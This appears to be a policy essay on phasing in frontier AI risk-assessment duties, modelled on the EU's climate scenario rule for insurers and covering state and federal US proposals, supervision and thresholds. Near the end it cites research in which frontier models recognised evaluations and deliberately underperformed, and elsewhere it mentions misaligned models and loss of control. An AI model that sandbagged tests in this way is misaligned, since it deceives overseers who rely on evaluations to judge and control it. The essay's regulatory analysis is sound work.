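On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws.

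The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. An executive order directs federal agencies but does not repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

Lawsuits can still put pressure on a state to change its law without a ruling. Colorado adopted a broader AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had decided, the state replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may have contributed, but Colorado had been reconsidering the law before they were filed.

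In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill that would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal mainly with risk transparency and incident reporting.

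In November, Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, which would let states keep rules that protect the public better. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, the month the RAISE Act takes effect. Broadband Breakfast points out that somebody would have to decide which state laws count as "more protective". That could be difficult if, for example, a state law required faster incident reporting than the federal law but defined incidents more narrowly.

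### How the sequences compare

AI duties took effect sooner after lawmakers passed them than the climate duty did. The EU gave AI providers about half as long to prepare as it gave insurers, partly because a regulation, unlike a directive, doesn't have to be written into national law. California gave developers only three months. That was probably manageable because the largest developers had already written frameworks, although they still had to check them against the new law.

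The table's California column starts with company policies and the Seoul commitments because California issued no guidance before SB 53. The intervals are approximate.

| | Climate scenarios, Article 45a | EU AI duty, Article 55 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft law or voluntary practice | EIOPA's opinion, 19 April 2021 | Code of Practice, 10 July 2025 | First company policy, September 2023; Seoul commitments, 21 May 2024 |
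| Statute | Published 8 January 2025 | Published 12 July 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025 |
| Application | 30 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| Order | Soft law 3 years 9 months before the statute | Soft law 1 year after the statute | First company policy 2 years before the statute |
| Time from statute to application | 2 years 1 month | 1 year 1 month | 3 months |
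| Source of the detail | The insurer's own methods, with EIOPA's opinion and worked examples as guidance | The Code, or other means that the Commission finds adequate | The developer's own published framework |

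## Views on how to phase in risk assessment duties for AI developers

Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York chose different sequences for introducing risk assessment duties, and people who build or study frontier AI disagree about which is best. Some want to begin with guidance or broad principles and make them stricter as testing methods improve. Others want binding duties at once, with details added later. Critics of both approaches doubt that requiring companies to assess themselves is the right tool.

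None of the works discussed here cites the EU's climate duty for insurers in support of these arguments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models with cars, aeroplanes and drugs in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He would copy the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aviation in the United States.

### Beginning with guidance

A detailed law can easily fail to cover a danger that nobody understands yet. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might one day help to produce biological weapons, or act on its own in ways that threatened humanity, but did not know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and failed to cover the worst dangers. Amodei links this to the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects are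 often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily.

Guidance suits this situation because an authority can correct it quickly, and a company can depart from it for good reason. Developers can try different tests, and lawmakers can later make the best ones compulsory.

Amodei still favored a law, though a limited one. Anthropic supported the transparency laws in California and New York, and a similar one in Illinois. Lawmakers could then use developers' disclosures to write safety rules once the risks were clearer.

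*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how requirements could become more specific over time. A principle might require frontier AI to be safe and secure, while a rule might require a company to test each model for dangerous capabilities under a fixed protocol. Rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes. Principles adapt better, but regulators need more time and skill to enforce them. The chapter recommends starting mostly with principles and adding rules later.

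Schuett and colleagues want lawmakers to begin with broad principles and add precise rules later. The principles would be mandatory from the start rather than issued first as guidance. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers comply, and governments would urgently build up the regulators' capacity. The AI Act, with its broad Article 55 and detailed Code of Practice, roughly fits this pattern.

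The chapter also treats some safety practices as readier for detailed rules than others. The table gives five examples.

| Practice | How specific a requirement could be | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting ordinary software flaws | Relatively specific | Companies can adapt "bug bounty" programmes, which reward outsiders for finding flaws |
| Reporting flaws peculiar to AI | Less specific | Developers often do not know how to fix them, and publishing them could do harm |
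| Marking AI-generated content | Fairly specific | Other fields already have standards to adapt |
| Research on AI risks | Fairly abstract | Researchers disagree about priorities |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | The best techniques keep changing |

The recommendations depend on seven assumptions. Five favour flexibility: the risks are poorly understood and change fast, many safety practices are new, developers are best placed to improve those practices, regulators lack expertise and information, and regulators are better at judging what a company does than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires. The last assumption is that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which is a reason to make the principles binding. Anyone who prefers voluntary guidance has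 to reject this assumption or show that something else, such as public pressure, makes up for the mismatch.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) offers a newer argument for introducing duties in order. It examines a policy blueprint from OpenAI and concludes that the blueprint's obligations, though presented as a list, form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. The most important requirements include evaluations of severe risks and comparable transparency reports. A regulator cannot usefully compare two companies' reports, for example, until someone has decided what both should measure.

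### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

EIOPA's opinion reached insurers through supervisors that could already order improvements. AI developers' voluntary commitments have had no such backing, so they depend on each company's willingness to honor them.

Voluntary commitments have a mixed record. METR had counted twelve safety policies by March 2025, but their existence does not show that companies follow them. On 29 September 2026 the leading developers signed another voluntary accord, this time at the White House, agreeing to police themselves. Two months later, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were "no new laws, no real enforcement".

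Even a good record might not be enough. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's warning that one company's defection could put the public at risk. Suppose each of ten developers has a 95% chance of keeping a safety promise in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten keep it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In reality the failures would not be independent, because one company's lapse gives the others a reason to relax too, as OpenAI reserved the right to do in 2025.

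Guidance has a serious weakness for frontier AI because developers can ignore it. An insurer that ignores guidance on climate scenarios mainly endangers its own customers, and most policyholders still benefit if most insurers follow it. A dangerous AI model, however, can harm people who have never dealt with its developer.

### Legislating before the methods are settled

By June 2026 Amodei had concluded that transparency was no longer enough. In four years, AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to pass a law. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had also shown that frontier models posed real cybersecurity risks, so lawmakers now knew what at least one of the dangers looked like.

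Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for slower improvement in the models themselves, to give work on risk prevention time to keep up. The legislative outline came at the end of November, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It has five elements:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks every time it began to train a new frontier model or deployed one internally. It would also disclose serious incidents.
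- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
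- **A speed limit.** Companies could not let AI improve itself without human involvement. One way to prevent this is to make a company wait before it uses a much more capable model to develop the next one.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

VandeHei and Allen say the waiting period might be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits voluntarily, but only for 14 days. It has also begun working with embedded evaluators and postponed training its next model from November to January. These steps show that a company can do more than the law requires, but Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one in the plan, probably because a company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors.

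In July, employees at several developers made the same point about competition in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 people had signed it by the day after publication. The statement, much of which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, warns that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems, while each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

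Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which all the companies would be better off if everyone slowed down, but each one gains by carrying on whatever the others do. A law can change this by requiring everyone to slow down. Companies do sometimes stop on their own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July hack of Hugging Face had forced his company to pause training.

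The letter supports Amodei's diagnosis more than it supports an immediate statute. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, which they wrote the world does not yet have. They did not ask for mandatory risk assessments, so someone who wants to develop methods before legislating could also have signed it.

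Amodei's proposals also show the danger of writing detail into a statute too soon. In June he proposed letting the government block or deter a model's deployment. By November his plan also covered internal training and included the speed limit and industry-wide pacing. If Congress had passed the June version at once, he would have been asking for amendments within half a year. That is a reason to put broad powers in the statute and leave the tests to a regulator, but broad powers are also what critics of the plan fear most.

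Skipping the guidance stage may save less time than it seems. EIOPA's opinion came only five months before the Commission's proposal, and supervisors could use it while lawmakers negotiated. Negotiations in the United States could be long. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto threat as a chance for light rules that address the main concerns.

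The lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI do not think these laws are enough. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged developers to work together to slow frontier AI development, which they called probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Supporters of a federal law can reply that competing companies need the government to enforce any such agreement.

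### The fear of helping the largest companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The reasoning, which VandeHei and Allen quote, is that risk assessments and tests are fixed costs that a big developer can absorb, especially if it sells a single family of models, but they do not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

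The arithmetic partly supports Sacks. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a developer with $20 billion in revenue, but 40% from a start-up with $50 million. If the law applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million, as California's main duties do, compliance would cost every covered company less than 4% of its revenue.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which developers to cover. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering models capable of causing catastrophes and using revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. In October, Sacks criticised a draft bill written by Anthropic, in a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that a threshold of 10²⁵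 operations would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing becomes cheaper. Lawmakers could raise it regularly or add a revenue test.

A revenue threshold would exempt a small company with a dangerous model, much as the EU exempts a small insurer on a vulnerable coast from climate scenario analysis. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long warned that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them.

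Some supporters of regulation also worry about capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah (2026) argues that Trump is wrong to reject regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not be left to design it. A higher threshold would not answer this objection, which is about who writes the rules. Lawmakers would need experts who do not work for the developers, but Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have too few.

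Sacks would instead leave safety to the developers. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggests that fears about AI are overblown and "becoming a panic". Some leaders of AI companies disagree. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was no way forward without regulation.

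### Instruments stronger than self-assessment

Other critics think an assessment duty asks too little. A company could describe a serious risk accurately and release the model anyway.

Licensing would prevent this by requiring permission first. Amodei's proposal, based on aviation regulation, comes close to licensing because a frontier model that failed external tests could not stay on the market. But officials would need enough expertise to justify refusing permission and enough independence not to refuse it for political reasons. Amodei therefore wants to limit the power to four defined risks and add protections against favouritism.

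Liability applies after harm occurs, but it gives a company a reason to find risks beforehand, because the company must pay for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. No regulator has to choose the company's methods. Amodei wants to keep existing liability alongside new regulation, so that complying with a safety law would not shield a company from lawsuits. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but doubts that liability alone is enough, because it leaves companies' incentives misaligned. One reason is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $10 billion caused $100 billion of damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the cost.

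Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and criticizes Amodei for asserting, with little argument, that careful work can make the risks very small. If that assertion is wrong, better assessments will not help much.

People who want a halt doubt that developers can make far more capable systems safe. A model's behaviour emerges from training, not from instructions written line by line, so developers cannot simply find and correct a faulty one. If nobody knows how to make such a system safe, an assessment can only confirm that the company should not build it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacks the bill as a plan for comprehensive government control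 over AI and advanced computing.

Amodei also rejects a halt, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a middle course in which developers would accept shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and would have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

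### Which disagreements are about facts

Three of the disputes are largely factual. One is whether AI will advance faster than regulators can revise their rules. Evidence from the past four years favours Amodei's view, but it supports flexible rules as well as early ones.

Another question is whether anyone can yet test reliably for the dangers. The answer probably differs by risk, just as Schuett and colleagues found some practices ready to be specified in more detail than others. Independent teams could test the same model without seeing one another's results. If they usually reached the same conclusion about a risk, a binding test for it would be easier to defend.

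The third question is whether companies comply without a law. Outside evaluators could check each promise in the White House accord against what the companies do, and publish the results by company. That would be better evidence than the companies' announcements or their critics' suspicions.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts, so better tests of a model's abilities cannot settle them. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei considers the loss of AI's medical benefits a serious drawback of not building it. Someone else might accept years of delay to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. People also differ on whether a government should have the power to stop a training run or a company should make that decision, and on how much competition they would give up for safety.

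The dispute over capture is partly about facts and partly about values. Economists can estimate what the duties would cost a start-up, but legislators have to decide how many start-ups they are willing to lose for a given reduction in risk.

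## The climate clause applied to a frontier AI developer

A version of Article 45a for frontier AI developers could be only slightly longer than the original. The clause below is an illustration, and no legislature has considered it. It follows the order of Article 45a and adds a public statement like the one in Article 51.

**Frontier risk scenarios (illustration only)**

1. A developer shall assess whether any model that it trains, uses internally or releases could materially contribute to catastrophic harm to people outside the company. It shall demonstrate its conclusion in its risk assessment.
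2. If the risk is material, the developer shall specify at least two scenarios for each kind of harm. In one, the model's dangerous capabilities remain below a common level that the supervisor publishes. In the other, they are significantly above it and a main safeguard fails. Until the supervisor publishes a level, the developer shall use the one in its own safety framework.
3. The developer shall analyse both scenarios before it first uses a significantly more capable model internally, without delay after a serious incident, and at least every six months.
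4. The developer shall review the scenarios every year and compare earlier ones with how its models behaved.
5. A small developer is exempt from paragraphs 2 to 4 unless one of its models comes close to a level in paragraph 2.
6. The developer shall publish its conclusion under paragraph 1, its main reasons and any action it has taken.

| Feature of the climate duty | Result for frontier AI | Main change |
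|---|---|---|
| General duty to assess all risks | Missing in most places | Lawmakers have to create it first |
| Materiality that the company demonstrates | Carries over | Compare each model with the last one assessed in full |
| Two prescribed scenarios | Needs changing | Capability levels replace temperatures |
| Three-year limit | Fails | Significant changes trigger the analysis |
| Exemption by size | Fails | A dangerous model ends the exemption |
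| Public statement | Carries over | Developers also publish their reasons |
| Supervisor with staff and powers | Needs building | Dedicated teams for a few companies |

### The general duty underneath

EIOPA's opinion could build on insurers' existing duty to assess all their material risks. Most AI developers had no such duty until the EU's duty began to apply in 2025 and California's in 2026. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

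The United States has no federal equivalent. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have drafted a possible one, which combines a duty of care for AI companies with a government power to block unsafe models. A duty of care normally means taking reasonable precautions against harming others, so it could cover dangers that nobody has named yet, as Article 45(2) of Solvency II does for insurers. The draft would also override state AI laws, so a weak duty of care could leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now.

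In an ORSA, an insurer asks what could hurt the company and its policyholders. AI duties mainly concern harm to others, which a developer has less commercial reason to reduce. The illustrative clause would therefore need a separate duty to reduce the risk, like the one in Article 55 of the AI Act.

### Showing whether a risk is material

Some developers already make arguments that resemble an insurer's materiality assessment. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). Anthropic found Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5 and saw no new alignment properties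 of concern.

An insurer might similarly report that its flood exposure has not changed since last year. This saves work, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over. Small changes can also add up. If each of ten successive models scored 5% higher than the one before on some dangerous task, a developer could call each increase immaterial, even though together they would raise the score by 63%. The developer should therefore compare each new model with the last one it assessed in full.

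California's definition of catastrophic risk sets a numerical threshold for harm. But a developer still has to judge how likely its model is to contribute to harm on that scale. Two developers could reach different conclusions from similar test results, as insurers with comparable climate exposures did.

### A common scale for the scenarios

Two degrees of warming means the same thing in every insurer's ORSA, and scientists outside the industry measure it. AI has no single measure of this kind.

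The closest equivalents to the climate clause's two-degree threshold are the capability thresholds that developers publish in their frameworks. Google DeepMind, for example, sets critical capability levels for dangers such as cyberattacks, with alert thresholds below them. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the first critical level. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and introducing safeguards sooner. A supervisor could build the two scenarios around such a level, with one below it and one well above it.

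The difficulty is that each company decides for itself when a model needs safeguards. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* contrasts Meta, which requires safeguards only when a model has every capability that a particular threat requires, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which may act when a model has only some of them. If an attack requires four capabilities and a model has three, Meta could add no safeguards while the other two companies added them to an equally capable model.

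Developers also often don't explain why they chose a threshold or how test results translate into the likelihood and severity of harm, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. A supervisor could start from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies. But it would have to find out where the companies disagree because the science is unsettled and where they only use different words. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly distinguishes problems that lack a scientific consensus from those where companies have not put agreed methods into practice.

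A numerical score might seem closer to a temperature. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts the international Basel III rules for banks to AI that developers use internally. One of Mehta's measures, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each range from 0 to 1. A model trained using 10²⁶ operations, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, would score 4 × 10²⁵. If its developer cut it off from most other systems and its reach fell to 0.05, it would score 4 × 10²⁴. The measure therefore depends on both the model's size and how a company uses it.

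Mehta's score would make a poor fixed reference point for a scenario, however, because it measures autonomy against the most autonomous system seen so far and reach against the most widely deployed one. An unchanged model's score would fall as other models advanced, even if the model could do just as much harm.

Mehta's proposed Capability Surge Index could be more useful because it tracks how fast the whole industry is advancing. Like warming, that pace is largely outside any one company's control. A supervisor could ask every developer to plan for a year in which progress continues at its recent rate and one in which that rate doubles. These scenarios would show whether a company's safety staff and safeguards could keep up. The company would still need capability levels to decide whether to release a model.

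Common levels will probably be easiest to set for cyberattacks, because testers can see whether a model completes an attack in a closed environment. Paragraph 2 lets developers use their own levels until common levels exist, so the duty would not depend on a standard that might never be adopted, as happened with insurers' sustainability risk plans.

### Thirteen flagship models in 45 months

The directive was published 1,360 days, or about 45 months, after EIOPA's opinion. Anthropic released its first Claude model on 14 March 2023 (*Introducing Claude*, 2023). By 5 December 2026, 1,362 days later, it had released at least 13 flagships, meaning the top model it offered for general use at the time, excluding restricted models and cheaper lines.

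Claude 2 followed in July 2023 and Claude 2.1 that November, according to the index of Anthropic's posts in Plushcap's *Jay Kreps appointed to Anthropic's Board of Directors*. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Claude* dates Claude 3 to March 2024. Claude Opus 4 came out before August 2025, when Anthropic updated it. The table lists the other eight. Their dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, except the last, which comes from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

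| Flagship | Launch | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 |

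The flagship releases in the table are 66 days apart on average. At that pace, a developer that analysed its scenarios only every three years would release about 16 flagships between analyses. Some releases change little, and Anthropic described Opus 4.1 as an incremental update. But even if only one in four brought a significant new risk, the developer would release about four such models without a new scenario analysis.

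Shorter intervals help. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a public risk report at least every six months, and more often if progress speeds up. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would have developers report every quarter, and after any material change, on how far they have automated their own AI research. Mehta suggests matching the interval to the time AI capabilities take to double, which Mehta estimates at weeks to a few quarters.

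At the recent pace, though, Anthropic would still release two or three flagship models in six months. The Solvency II rule that insurers must carry out a new ORSA when their risk profile changes significantly is a better template than any fixed interval. Anthropic did something similar in its August 2026 risk report, where it expressed greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

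A new model can also change a developer's risks before the public sees it. Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that companies use their most capable models internally for weeks before release. Paragraph 3 therefore requires the analysis before the first internal use.

### Small developers with dangerous models

An exemption based on size alone could leave out a small developer with a dangerous model.

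Anthropic's proposal would cover a company only if it trains models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would not cover a start-up with $20 million of revenue and a $200 million research budget, even if the start-up trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations that gave substantial help with biological weapons. The model would also fall below California's compute threshold, though the EU's Article 55 would apply if the start-up offered it in the EU. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities.

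The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, instead of selecting models by criteria such as training compute. It notes that this approach is common in financial services and insurance, where risky products change quickly. The approach fits most of the illustrative clause, since a company's governance and internal use of AI affect all its models, but it would not cover the start-up.

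Paragraph 5 ends the start-up's exemption when its model comes close to a dangerous level. Solvency II has no equivalent for small insurers with high climate exposure. The start-up would still need to test its model under paragraph 1 to find out how dangerous it is. A supervisor could run those tests free of charge, which would cost the public little if few small companies trained such models.

### What the public learns

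Requiring AI developers to publish only a brief statement, as insurers do, would be weaker than California law, which already requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

Anthropic proposes a stricter test. An outsider with only public information should be able to follow most of the reasoning in a risk report and reach roughly the same view of the risk as someone who has seen everything. Developers would still keep some details secret, such as test results that could help someone build a weapon. An independent evaluator would read the full report and publish an opinion on whether the cuts were justified.

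Developers that publish more could also have to repeat the same report for several authorities, which was one of the insurers' complaints about their sustainability risk plans. Delaney offers a common reporting standard for internal use that would serve California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice.

### A supervisor with staff and powers

Several writers have applied financial supervision to AI, though they draw mostly on banking, and none of the works discussed here adapts the ORSA. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as officials' power to see a company's internal documents and question its staff, combined with discretion over when to intervene. Wills would ban companies from activities such as training models above a compute threshold unless they submit to supervision. At first, supervisors would mainly collect reports and spread good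 safety practices. They could later delay a release or revoke a licence if they found serious risks.

Financial supervisors usually begin by checking how a company manages risk, and examine the underlying data more closely when something looks wrong. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that this flexibility matters even more for AI, which has no agreed measure of risk comparable to Value-at-Risk in finance. As a guide to staffing, it notes that in 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size for five frontier developers would total 75 to 100 people, while the EU unit that evaluates models has 36.

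A shortage of staff can make a strict rule ineffective. Under OpenAI's policy blueprint, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to test models before release. But it could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with releases.

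Officials who work closely with one company may also start to share its views or hope for a better-paid job there. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry-funded body that could pay market salaries under the oversight of a government agency. But each developer would have a seat on its board, so the companies would help govern the body that checks them. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a more independent arrangement. Examiners would work inside each company, while a separate federal team would test for the same kind of risk across all of them, using tests the companies have never seen.

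Supervisors also need to decide what happens after a bad result. In an ORSA, one does not by itself raise an insurer's capital requirement. Mehta would instead tie safeguards to scores, so that a riskier model automatically faced stricter controls, such as tighter network isolation or more audits. This would make findings harder to ignore, but it would also reward a developer for producing a good score.

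Mehta tries to limit this problem by weighting each hour of adversarial testing by the tester's independence and access to the model. Suppose a company's own staff, whose independence counts as 0.3, test a model for 1,000 hours with full access. They contribute 300 weighted hours. Mehta provisionally weights access to only the model's answers at 0.2, so fully independent testers who spend 500 hours with that access contribute 100 weighted hours. Full access would raise their contribution to 500, so the company could improve its score by giving outsiders more access.

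### A phased schedule

Insurers knew early what was coming and had worked examples before the duty applied, and Article 45a did not depend on a technical standard. These features of the climate sequence are worth keeping for AI. Negotiating the law took the longest, so lawmakers could put every binding step for AI in one statute, with triggers that bring the later steps into force without another vote.

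| Step | Trigger | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General duty | The statute takes effect | Developers assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report incidents and notify the supervisor of large training runs. The supervisor can demand information and order improvements |
| 2. Guidance | Three months after step 1 | The supervisor publishes worked examples of materiality assessments and scenarios |
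| 3. Binding scenarios | The supervisor publishes its first common capability level, or 12 months pass after step 1 | Paragraphs 2 to 4 of the illustrative clause apply |
| 4. Outside examination | A model reaches an alert level, or a serious incident occurs | Evaluators chosen by the supervisor test the model and the developer's safeguards |
| 5. Permission in advance | Evaluators find a model above a common level, or cannot rule it out | The developer needs approval to train, use or release models at least as capable |

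*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a similar progression. Companies would first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need approval, which rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already require.

The first step is binding, unlike EIOPA's opinion, because developers can revise voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute, for example, has urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause.

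If the statute took effect on 1 July 2027, guidance would be due by 1 October 2027 and the scenarios would become binding by 1 July 2028. That is much faster than the climate sequence, but a developer releasing a flagship model every 66 days would still launch five or six in the first year.

The most serious objection is that steps 4 and 5 begin only after someone notices danger. Tests may miss it. Mehta cites research in which frontier models recognised evaluations and deliberately performed worse. A model could also become dangerous during weeks of internal use, before any outsider examines it. A developer cannot recall a stolen model, whereas an insurer that underestimates flooding can usually raise its prices the following year.

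Lawmakers could partly address this by giving the supervisor, from step 1, the power to stop a model in an emergency. As a safeguard, Anthropic suggests that emergency orders lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. But a new agency would then have its strongest power when it had the least experience, and it would still need some sign of danger before using that power. Lawmakers who doubt that tests can provide that sign in time would have reason to require permission from the start.
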